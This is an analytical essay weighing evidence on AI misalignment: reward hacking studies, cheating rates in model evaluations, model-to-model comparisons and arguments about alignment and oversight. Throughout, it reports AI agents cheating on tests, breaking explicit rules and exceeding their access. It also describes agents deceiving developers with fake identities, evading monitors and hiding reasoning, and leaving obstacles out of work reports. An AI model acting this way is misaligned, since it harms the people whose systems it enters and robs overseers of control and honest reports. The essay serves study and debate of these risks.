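Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that AI scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future. They argue that a single example is not enough, even when the worst case is a catastrophe, because it may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have misjudged it, and we can tell which only if it happens repeatedly. They accept that their analogy with chimpanzees fails in one respect, since the chimpanzees' abilities were not growing every few months.

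The paperclip argument predicts that a system will do harm when harm is the best means to its goal. Testing that prediction requires a situation in which harm is the best means, so it is legitimate for the blackmail study to remove the harmless options. The criticism applies when people treat the result as the rate of blackmail to expect in ordinary offices, where an assistant could ask a manager.

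Staged tests can also mislead if the model recognises them. It might behave better than usual, or it might misbehave because the scenario seems to call for it, so the error could go either way. One piece of evidence for such recognition is that models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. Summerfield and colleagues doubt this evidence, pointing out that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without any information about where its own computer is. The agents' attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to attribute all such misbehaviour to staging, because nobody had scripted the attack.

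A better design would leave the honest route open and gradually make it less rewarding. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) comes close to this. In its simulated businesses, agents make economic decisions under fixed limits for up to 30 periods while their performance targets rise step by step. Every model tested broke some limits, even when not explicitly asked to. As the targets rose, some agents began to break limits they had previously kept, while others went on complying. Whether an agent kept a given limit could also depend on whether the pressure came from the user, another party or the agent's own task.

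An agent that cared only about its score would break a limit as soon as doing so raised the score. The agents that broke limits later behaved more like employees with a quota, who stay honest while the quota is within reach. This is better than how a paperclip maximiser would behave, but it means that an owner can make a well-behaved agent misbehave just by asking for more. Some of the figures need caution because a single language model judged several types of violation.

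### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The experiments partly support the AI Frontiers essay's argument about imitation. In their stated preferences, the models value many different things, show diminishing returns and discount the future as people do. The model that ran a shop in Anthropic's office was, if anything, too accommodating to customers.

Human-like behaviour can still be harmful. Summerfield and colleagues note that the training text is full of people's schemes to deceive others and gain power, which a model could copy as it copies other kinds of planning. Blackmailing somebody over an affair, for example, is a human idea. If the self-copying explanation of the number games is correct, imitation can also cause runaway behaviour, because after enough steps the nearest example for the model to copy is its own last move.

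There is less evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes matters worse. Hadshar cites early experiments in which models with more training on human feedback expressed more desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. Training on human feedback is itself reinforcement learning, so comparing models trained this way with models trained on checkable tasks means comparing two rewards.

Reasoning models, which are trained heavily on checkable tasks, do not all behave alike. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which such models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for o3, but object that the experimenters' definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves that might just have been bad. The only reasoning model in the vending simulation,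 o3-mini, spent long periods doing almost nothing. The two models in the number games were not reasoning models, so their escalation cannot have come from heavy training on checkable tasks.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen such behaviour is still OpenAI's account of its research model, whose training rewarded persistence and occasionally rewarded cheating. But that is one company's explanation of one model, and the experiments compare products that differ in size, training text and much else besides reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect, a developer could save copies of the same model before and after reinforcement learning and test both on the two-level eating game and the rising targets. Outsiders could run the comparison if a developer published both copies.

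## Whether misbehaviour falls as capability grows

Without that experiment, researchers can still compare each new model with earlier ones. According to the growth argument, capability alone does not correct a wrong goal. Dung left open the possibility that misbehaviour fades as models improve. If it does, a sceptic can dismiss the failures of 2025 and 2026 as temporary early problems.

Developers change their training methods from one model to the next, which makes it harder to test whether greater capability by itself reduces misbehaviour. If a newer model behaves better, the reason may be its extra skill or the extra work done on its goals.

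### How much capability has grown

METR usually measures models by their time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR gave no exact figure because only five of its 228 tasks take people that long.

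These figures are rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress.

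In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When the models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

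*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a METR investigation of progress at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) The investigation used the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evidence for this acceleration is weaker if one counts only the models Anthropic has released.

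Several blunders that people used to cite against AI have disappeared or become much rarer. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the success rate on hour-long software tasks at over 40%, up from under 5% two years earlier. The complaint that AI systems lose track of long tasks is now the most outdated. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting any route into it. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take control of the network, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours. The exercise was easier than a real attack, because no security staff fought back and a router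 fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

False statements have become rarer without disappearing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol made, in a test built from conversations where users had complained of errors. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests.)

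### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

Before language-model agents became common, Pan and colleagues directly tested how capability affects misbehaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), they trained agents of varying capability on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, and scored each agent on both its training reward and what the designers wanted. In one environment, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks joined the motorway, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, because joining slows the other cars down.

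Some invented figures show how stopping one car can raise the average speed. If nine cars do 60 miles an hour while the tenth stands still on the slip road, the average is 54. If the tenth joins and all ten slow to 50, the average is 50. The larger network therefore scores higher by keeping the tenth car stopped, even though its driver never gets home.

Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true one. Sometimes this change came suddenly as the network grew, which they call a phase transition. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning.

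Gao and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), studied what happens as training pushes harder on an imperfect reward. Their reward came from a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to check the results would have taken too many labels, so a second, fixed network, the "gold" reward model, stood in for people. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

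R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and so measures how far training has moved it. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Taking α = 2 and β = 1 for illustration, the gold score is 2 at *d* = 1 and peaks at about 2.7 when *d* is also about 2.7. It falls to just under 2 at *d* = 5 and reaches zero at about 7.4, where all the benefit of training has gone. Past the peak, the model gets better at pleasing the learned reward and worse by the standard that the reward was supposed to represent.

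A larger reward model can delay the decline. The effect of extra preference data is less clear, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so weak models can also exploit a reward, though more crudely.

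All these experiments kept the flawed reward in place, which is the right way to test whether greater capability corrects a wrong goal by itself, and mostly it did not. But a company can replace a reward once it sees the results, so the experiments don't show how successive commercial models will behave.

### Cheating in recent tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, compares five models on hacking exercises with fixed rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or went outside the task to reach its goal by a shortcut. The Decoder gives the rates:

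| Developer | Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, so chance could shift it by a point or two. If the other models had about as many runs, neither company's figures show a clear trend. AISI also saw no clear trend with capability across the five models. It concluded that the details of a model's training substantially affect how much it cheats. The rates are lower bounds, because an automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some.

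Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, misbehaved in a larger share of runs in AISI's incident that summer, but the two rates are not comparable because the tasks, internet access and definition of misbehaviour all differed.

METR (2026) got a worse result for GPT-5.6 Sol than AISI did. On METR's software tasks, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Since Sol's rate was unremarkable in AISI's exercises, a model's cheating rate evidently applies only to the test on which it was measured.

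The cheating also made Sol's capability hard to measure. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Anyone who plots capability against misbehaviour first has to decide whether to count a successful cheat as capability or as misbehaviour.

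### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and published direct comparisons of the two. AISI ran the simulation in the last row of the table, and OpenAI ran the other tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% | Covers one narrow situation |
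| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Mostly low stakes |
| Attacked a forbidden shortcut during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% | Astra often considered whether the exercise was impossible on purpose |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% | OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour |
| Caused unintended harm in workplace tasks, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% | Deliberately ambiguous tasks |
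| Received a serious flag in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags | The monitor relied on each model's written reasoning |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% | Takes skill as well as willingness |

The replayed tasks are the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had both models continue from there. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. One of Astra's serious flags was for taking a secret key from a running service and using it to read Slack messages, when the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications. Astra also searched for login details more often than Sol did, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer.

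These results count against any claim that misbehaviour must rise with capability. OpenAI credits the improvement to changes in Astra's training, from the choice of pre-training text to the grading of its behaviour in reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that greater capability reduced misbehaviour. OpenAI built some of the tests after it finished training Astra, so at least part of the improvement carried over to situations the training had not covered.

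AISI's simulation suggests the opposite. AISI gave the models difficult hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Language models played the outside world, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

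All three models faced the same simulation, but the measure combines what a model is inclined to do with what it is able to do. A weaker model that started an attack and failed would count as harmless, so the number of attempted attacks would be a better guide to the models' goals. The system card gives a different figure for Astra, 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%). That figure comes from a different set-up, so the gap between 12% and 29.2% does not measure a change in Astra.

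Astra also seemed to suspect in many runs that it was in a simulation. It might behave better on a real network, though AISI notes that in earlier incidents other models wrongly described their real surroundings as simulated before they acted. Astra's apparent awareness of testing also casts doubt on results that favour it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, so Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

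The improvement did not continue with the next model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI was judging the model against its own standards, so GPT-6.1 Astra may not have been worse than GPT-6 Astra.

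OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also far more skilled, and broke into Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 hours. Between the two models, capability rose and misbehaviour stayed roughly level, as one would expect from the growth argument.

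Resistance to misuse has improved over a longer period. The government's 2025 summary reports that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. This measures how well a model withstands a determined user, and gives little evidence of how it behaves when nobody is trying to get round its rules.

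### Lower rates, more failures

The number of failures can rise even when the failure rate falls sharply. Suppose a model fails badly in 1 task out of 100 and people give it 1,000 tasks a month, so it fails 10 times a month. Its successor fails in 1 task out of 1,000, but people trust it with 100,000 tasks a month, so it fails 100 times.

Each later failure may also do more damage, because people give more authority to a system they trust. If failures rise from 10 to 100 a month and the average cost of each rises from £100 to £1,000, the monthly damage rises from £1,000 to £100,000. AISI similarly says that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stayed constant, because more capable models may find more damaging ways to cheat. At the rates found on OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra would produce a larger number of serious flags than Sol if staff gave it a little over twice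 as many tasks.

A sceptic can fairly object that the successor also completed 99,900 tasks without a bad failure, compared with 990 before. For ordinary losses, the failure rate per task is the right measure, just as travellers care about accidents per flight rather than the yearly total. The total matters more when nobody can undo the harm. If each task independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such harm, the chance of it happening at least once is nearly 10% over 100,000 tasks, and over 10 million it is almost certain to happen.

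### What customers notice

The sceptic's best reply is that better models are easier to instruct and that companies fix what their customers notice. AISI's simulation supports the point about instructions. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra's attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500.

There is also commercial evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* describes how OpenAI presented good alignment, from following templates to communicating more openly, as a selling point at launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises how closely the new model follows customers' templates and the conventions of their professions. Customers will also complain about an agent that buys things without permission. In OpenAI's workplace tests, with the usual instructions, the rate of unauthorised transactions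 fell from 7.4% for Sol to 4.3% for Astra. OpenAI even held back GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had anything to complain about.

This pressure is real, but it does not reduce failures that stay hidden. For example, a model might have 100 bad failures a month, of which customers notice 90. If its developer removes 81 of those and none of the hidden 10, customers see failures fall from 90 to 9, but 10 of the 19 that remain are hidden.

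GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions are a small example of a failure that customers may miss. A user can see at once that a slide ignores the company template, but will find it much harder to see that a report has left out an obstacle, and the report may look better without it. OpenAI found this problem by testing for it, so developers can find some hidden failures by looking for them, without waiting for complaints.

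Asking a model whether it misbehaved is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

Developers could also make hidden failures more common by accident. If they train a model against every failure they detect, it may learn to behave well or to avoid detection, and either would reduce the number of failures they find. METR therefore found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI's methods had caught it. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies.

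Evidence could contradict that position, because it depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors catch, which researchers can measure. Suppose the monitor on the replayed coding tasks caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's. Sol's 73 flags and Astra's 34 would then each mean about 81 actual cases, so serious misbehaviour would not have fallen.

No published figure suggests that detection fell that far, but it may have fallen somewhat. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. These results mostly measure ability, and a model that can hide its reasoning on request won't necessarily do so unasked. OpenAI also expects monitors to catch many highly destructive actions without reading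 the model's reasoning.

OpenAI also checked whether the improvement came from Astra recognising that it was being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, though Astra may have recognised some tests without showing it in its written reasoning.

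METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers how to analyse whether training may hide evidence of worse misalignment. METR says the usual test before release cannot settle this, because an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

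## Whether to do alignment work now

People therefore have to decide about alignment work without knowing whether capable models have good goals. Some look to AI researchers for guidance. Katja Grace, the critic of the paperclip argument, leads AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed researchers four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026.

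### What researchers say when asked

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents read a statement of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell. He says that a system's objective may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. He also says that any sufficiently capable system will protect itself and acquire resources to succeed at its task, and that if its objective depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the others to extremes. For example, a delivery system scored only on speed would accept any amount of danger to save a second.

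AI Impacts then asked whether the argument points at an important problem. Scott Alexander reported the 2016 answers to the same question on Slate Star Codex, his blog at the time.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 41% |
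| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 13% |

Opinion changed more on the value of working on the problem today. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, about a third of respondents thought such work at least as valuable as work on other problems in AI. In 2023, 70% did. But only 31% in 2023 thought it more valuable, while 30% thought it less valuable. Over half thought the problem harder than others in the field.

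So the typical respondent in 2023 thought alignment was an important and difficult problem that deserved about as much attention as any other. Some may have thought it could wait, and others that nobody could make progress on it yet, but the survey had no question about their reasons.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, says that 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, up from 70% in 2023 and nearly half in 2016. AI Impacts includes policy research in its definition of safety research, so these answers do not measure support for alignment work alone. Asked about possible dangers of the next 30 years, 46% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83% for the spread of false information.

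### How much weight the surveys can bear

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. Only 15% answered in 2023, and 10% in the latest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 rate as typical for a survey of that size. AI Impacts offered participants $50, which should have attracted some people with no special interest in AI risk. In the paper's peer-reviewed version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

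Still, people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and comparing groups by seniority or country cannot rule this out. If the 85% who did not respond in 2023 were only half as likely as those who did to think Russell's argument describes an important problem, the share among everyone contacted would be about 49% instead of 86%. That would be much weaker support, but still far too many people to dismiss as a fringe.

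Portfolio also reports that the latest sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for people to survey. The answers date from 2024, so they don't reflect the break-ins of 2026.

Wording has a large effect on some answers. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date for even odds was 2098. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds of the first milestone 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put them 34 years away.

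The estimates of catastrophe are steadier but not quite consistent. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group answered the same question about catastrophe caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that the median was at least 5% across four wordings. The surveys are therefore much stronger evidence that the risk is not negligible than they are for any particular number, including the 10% that Portfolio reports as the latest median for the general question.

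The question about Russell's argument has a different weakness, because it gives respondents a persuasive case for one side and no reply. Respondents could also agree that the argument points at an important problem because they had flawed objectives like the boat's in mind, without believing that capable systems will protect themselves.

A smaller survey, published in 2025, examined why experts disagree. It was sent to 1,090 people with experience in AI, machine learning or AI safety, of whom 111 took part. They tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main premises of the paperclip argument. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the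 arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may look for the arguments. Either way, many experts who dismiss the paperclip argument may never have encountered that premise.

In the interviews analyzed in *analyze transcripts*, some AI researchers rejected the alignment argument because they expected people to test systems and add safeguards before using them. Others thought designers would not choose a dangerous objective, or that imperfect alignment would be good enough. These are all predictions about what developers will do, and OpenAI's handling of its hacking tests counts against the first.

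### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody lives there, and a colony would fill up slowly enough for its inhabitants to notice. Working on the problem now would waste effort and would probably rest on wrong assumptions about the colony.

Russell replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that nobody is trying to crowd Mars, whereas companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He also asked readers to imagine an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years. Few people would call it too soon to start working on a defence, because the work might take most of that time.

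A distant danger may still need work now. Russell and Allan Dafoe point out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom explicitly declined to base his case on an imminent breakthrough. Slate Star Codex cites research in which people who expected advanced AI soon were only modestly more likely to think it dangerous.

Starting alignment work earlier raises the chance of finishing it before a system capable of catastrophe arrives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the work takes five years and that such a system has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, a 30% chance of arriving in five to ten years, and a 50% chance of arriving later. People who start now have an 80% chance of finishing in time. If they wait five years, their chance falls to 50%.

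Waiting therefore leaves people unprepared in an extra 30% of cases. If being unprepared leads to catastrophe one time in ten, waiting adds three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. For a sceptic who thinks it does so one time in a thousand, waiting adds 0.03 points. That is still a large risk if the catastrophe would kill everyone, but it is small enough for a sceptic to prefer work on harms that are certain to happen.

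The five years are a guess, and nobody knows how long the work will take. This uncertainty favours starting early, because trying the work is one of the few ways to find out. A sceptic could reply that if the work takes only a few months once the dangerous system's design is clear, there is little reason to begin before then. That reply is more plausible if dangerous abilities develop slowly and visibly, as Ng expects, and less plausible if the first capable system with a wrong goal can hide that goal.

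### Work on the wrong kind of system

A better objection in Ng's comparison is that people who plan too early may plan for the wrong thing. Someone who spent the early 2000s working out how to write human values in computer code would have been preparing for machines quite unlike language models.

Suppose alignment work begun now has a 60% chance of suiting the systems that turn out to be dangerous, while work begun in five years is certain to suit them. Suppose also that suitable work succeeds 80% of the time if begun now and 50% of the time if begun in five years. If researchers had only one attempt, starting now would succeed in 48% of cases (60% of 80%), slightly less than the 50% for waiting. But researchers who discover after five years that their methods do not fit can start again, no later than those who waited. The second attempt would succeed in half of the 40% of cases where the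 first methods did not fit, raising the early start's total from 48% to 68%.

The early attempt uses money and people that could have gone to other work. It could also do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) mention in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a fairly effective but unreliable method might give a false impression of safety and so make people less careful. In the example, researchers who never notice that their methods do not fit will not make the second attempt.

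Some evidence suggests that early work carries over to later systems. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that played simple video games, using people's judgements of which of two clips showed better behaviour. The same basic method later became a standard way to train chatbots. GPT-4o's flattery exposed a serious weakness in the method, but developers could discover and study that weakness only because they had the method.

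More recent efforts have also produced measurable results, such as the drop in serious flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI credits to changes in training. This counts against the view that alignment work on present systems is as premature as planning towns on Mars, though it does not show that the methods would work on a system trying to deceive its makers.

### Four ways to survive

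Someone might accept all this and still prefer another defence. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes leaving people alive but unable to control their own future. The philosophers describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

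- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** the systems become extremely powerful but have goals that destroying humanity would not serve.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity needs only one of these to come true. The philosophers compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a danger gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path.

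If each defence has a 50% chance of holding, even when the others have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. Raising alignment's chance of holding to 75% halves that risk to about 3.1%. If the other three each have a 90% chance of holding, the same improvement lowers the risk only from 0.05% to 0.025%. The value of alignment work therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts the other defences. The defences may also fail together, since a company in a hurry is likely to neglect both its models' goals and its monitoring.

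In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the philosophers are too pessimistic about the alignment story. They are pessimistic partly because they think companies will build AI workers to serve some people's interests over others', which will bring the systems into conflict with humans. Svarc answers that nation-states also favour some people's welfare over others' and come into conflict, yet this alone gives little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. One would also need to describe how the conflict leads to destruction.

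The philosophers also appeal to instrumental convergence. Svarc replies, much as Thorstad does, that a reason to want some power is not a reason to want as much as possible. The philosophers would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is an AI's best option even when doing so destroys humanity.

Finally, Svarc examines their evidence that present alignment methods are inadequate. They cite a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues on goal misgeneralisation and DeepMind's list of alignment failures. One model in the paper learned to ask a question before evaluating any expression, even when it already had the numbers it needed. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to go wrong, and one had a known remedy. About half of the failures on DeepMind's list happened before training on human feedback existed, so they cannot be failures of that method.

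Svarc is right that these examples do not show that alignment will fail. But this reply gives limited support for skipping the work, because Svarc assumes that people will have made serious efforts at alignment before extremely powerful systems exist, and considers whether destruction would still be likely. The chance that alignment succeeds may be high partly because people work on it.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

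In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for relying on defences other than alignment. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods and have good reasons to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and want people to limit that power.

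They argue that the paperclip story assumes people will give a machine enormous power before it has proved reliable with less. A system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at ordinary business tasks first, and nobody would then give it more power. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. The main defences they propose are outside the model: better computer security, monitoring, strict limits on access, and institutions that can recover from failures. These also help against criminals who misuse AI.

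This is a sensible programme, and much of it would be worth doing even if every model were aligned. But it depends on people being able to decide how much power a system gets, and nobody had decided to give OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face did shut them out, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. Their approach relies mainly on the oversight story and partly on slow adoption, and it becomes less dependable as systems get better at breaking through barriers.

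### Following instructions only

A more modest aim is to make AI systems do what their operators ask and leave the choice of values to people. This avoids the difficult question of whose values a machine should have. An operator who gets a bad result can also give a new instruction.

Building AI that follows instructions is an alternative to value alignment, but it still requires alignment in the narrow sense. Training has to produce a system that really aims to follow instructions, including an instruction to stop, and keeps doing so in situations unlike its training. For example, OpenAI's agents broke an explicit rule. The approach also assumes that the people giving instructions are decent and well informed, or that somebody can restrain them if they are not.

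### Legal rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes protecting people by giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Salib and Goldstein argue that if an AI has its own goals and people could switch it off at any time, it has a reason to strike first, and people who know this have a reason to strike before the AI does.

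Some invented scores show how trade might help keep the peace. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks while the other is peaceful gets 5, and its victim gets 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does. Now suppose enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, which adds 3 to each side's score as long as both keep the peace. Each side then gets 6 from peace but still only 5 from a surprise attack, so a side that expects the other to stay peaceful does best by staying peaceful too.

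A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking first, so the law has to help the two sides trust each other as well as make trade profitable. The trade also has to remain worth more to the AI than what it could gain by force. A paperclip maximiser that could do all of people's work itself might value their labour less than the land and energy they use. Finally, contracts need a party with fairly stable aims. The aims of the agents on OpenAI's message board changed with the latest post, so it is unclear who would have signed a contract for them.

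Unlike the instruction-following approach, legal rights could in principle work with an AI whose goals nobody wanted. The philosophers' alignment story requires only that destroying humanity would not serve the AI's goals. That could be true even of an AI that is misaligned in the ordinary sense, if it gained more from peace than from conflict.

### Slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff he was open to slowing down.

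Researchers are divided on how fast AI should progress. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 34% would have been most optimistic about humanity's future if global progress were faster over the next five years, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if it stayed at the current pace. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. The greater support for slowing or pausing may reflect the events of that summer, but it may also reflect a small and different sample.

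In the example about starting dates, if a slowdown delayed every arrival by five years, people who start now would finish in time in every case. People who wait five years would finish in time in 80% of cases, the same share as if they had started now without the slowdown. But if nobody uses the extra time for alignment or some other defence, the danger arrives later. Only a lasting ban, the cultural plateau in the philosophers' scheme, would remove the need for that work. Rival companies and countries would also have to take part in either measure, or the more cautious developers would fall behind.

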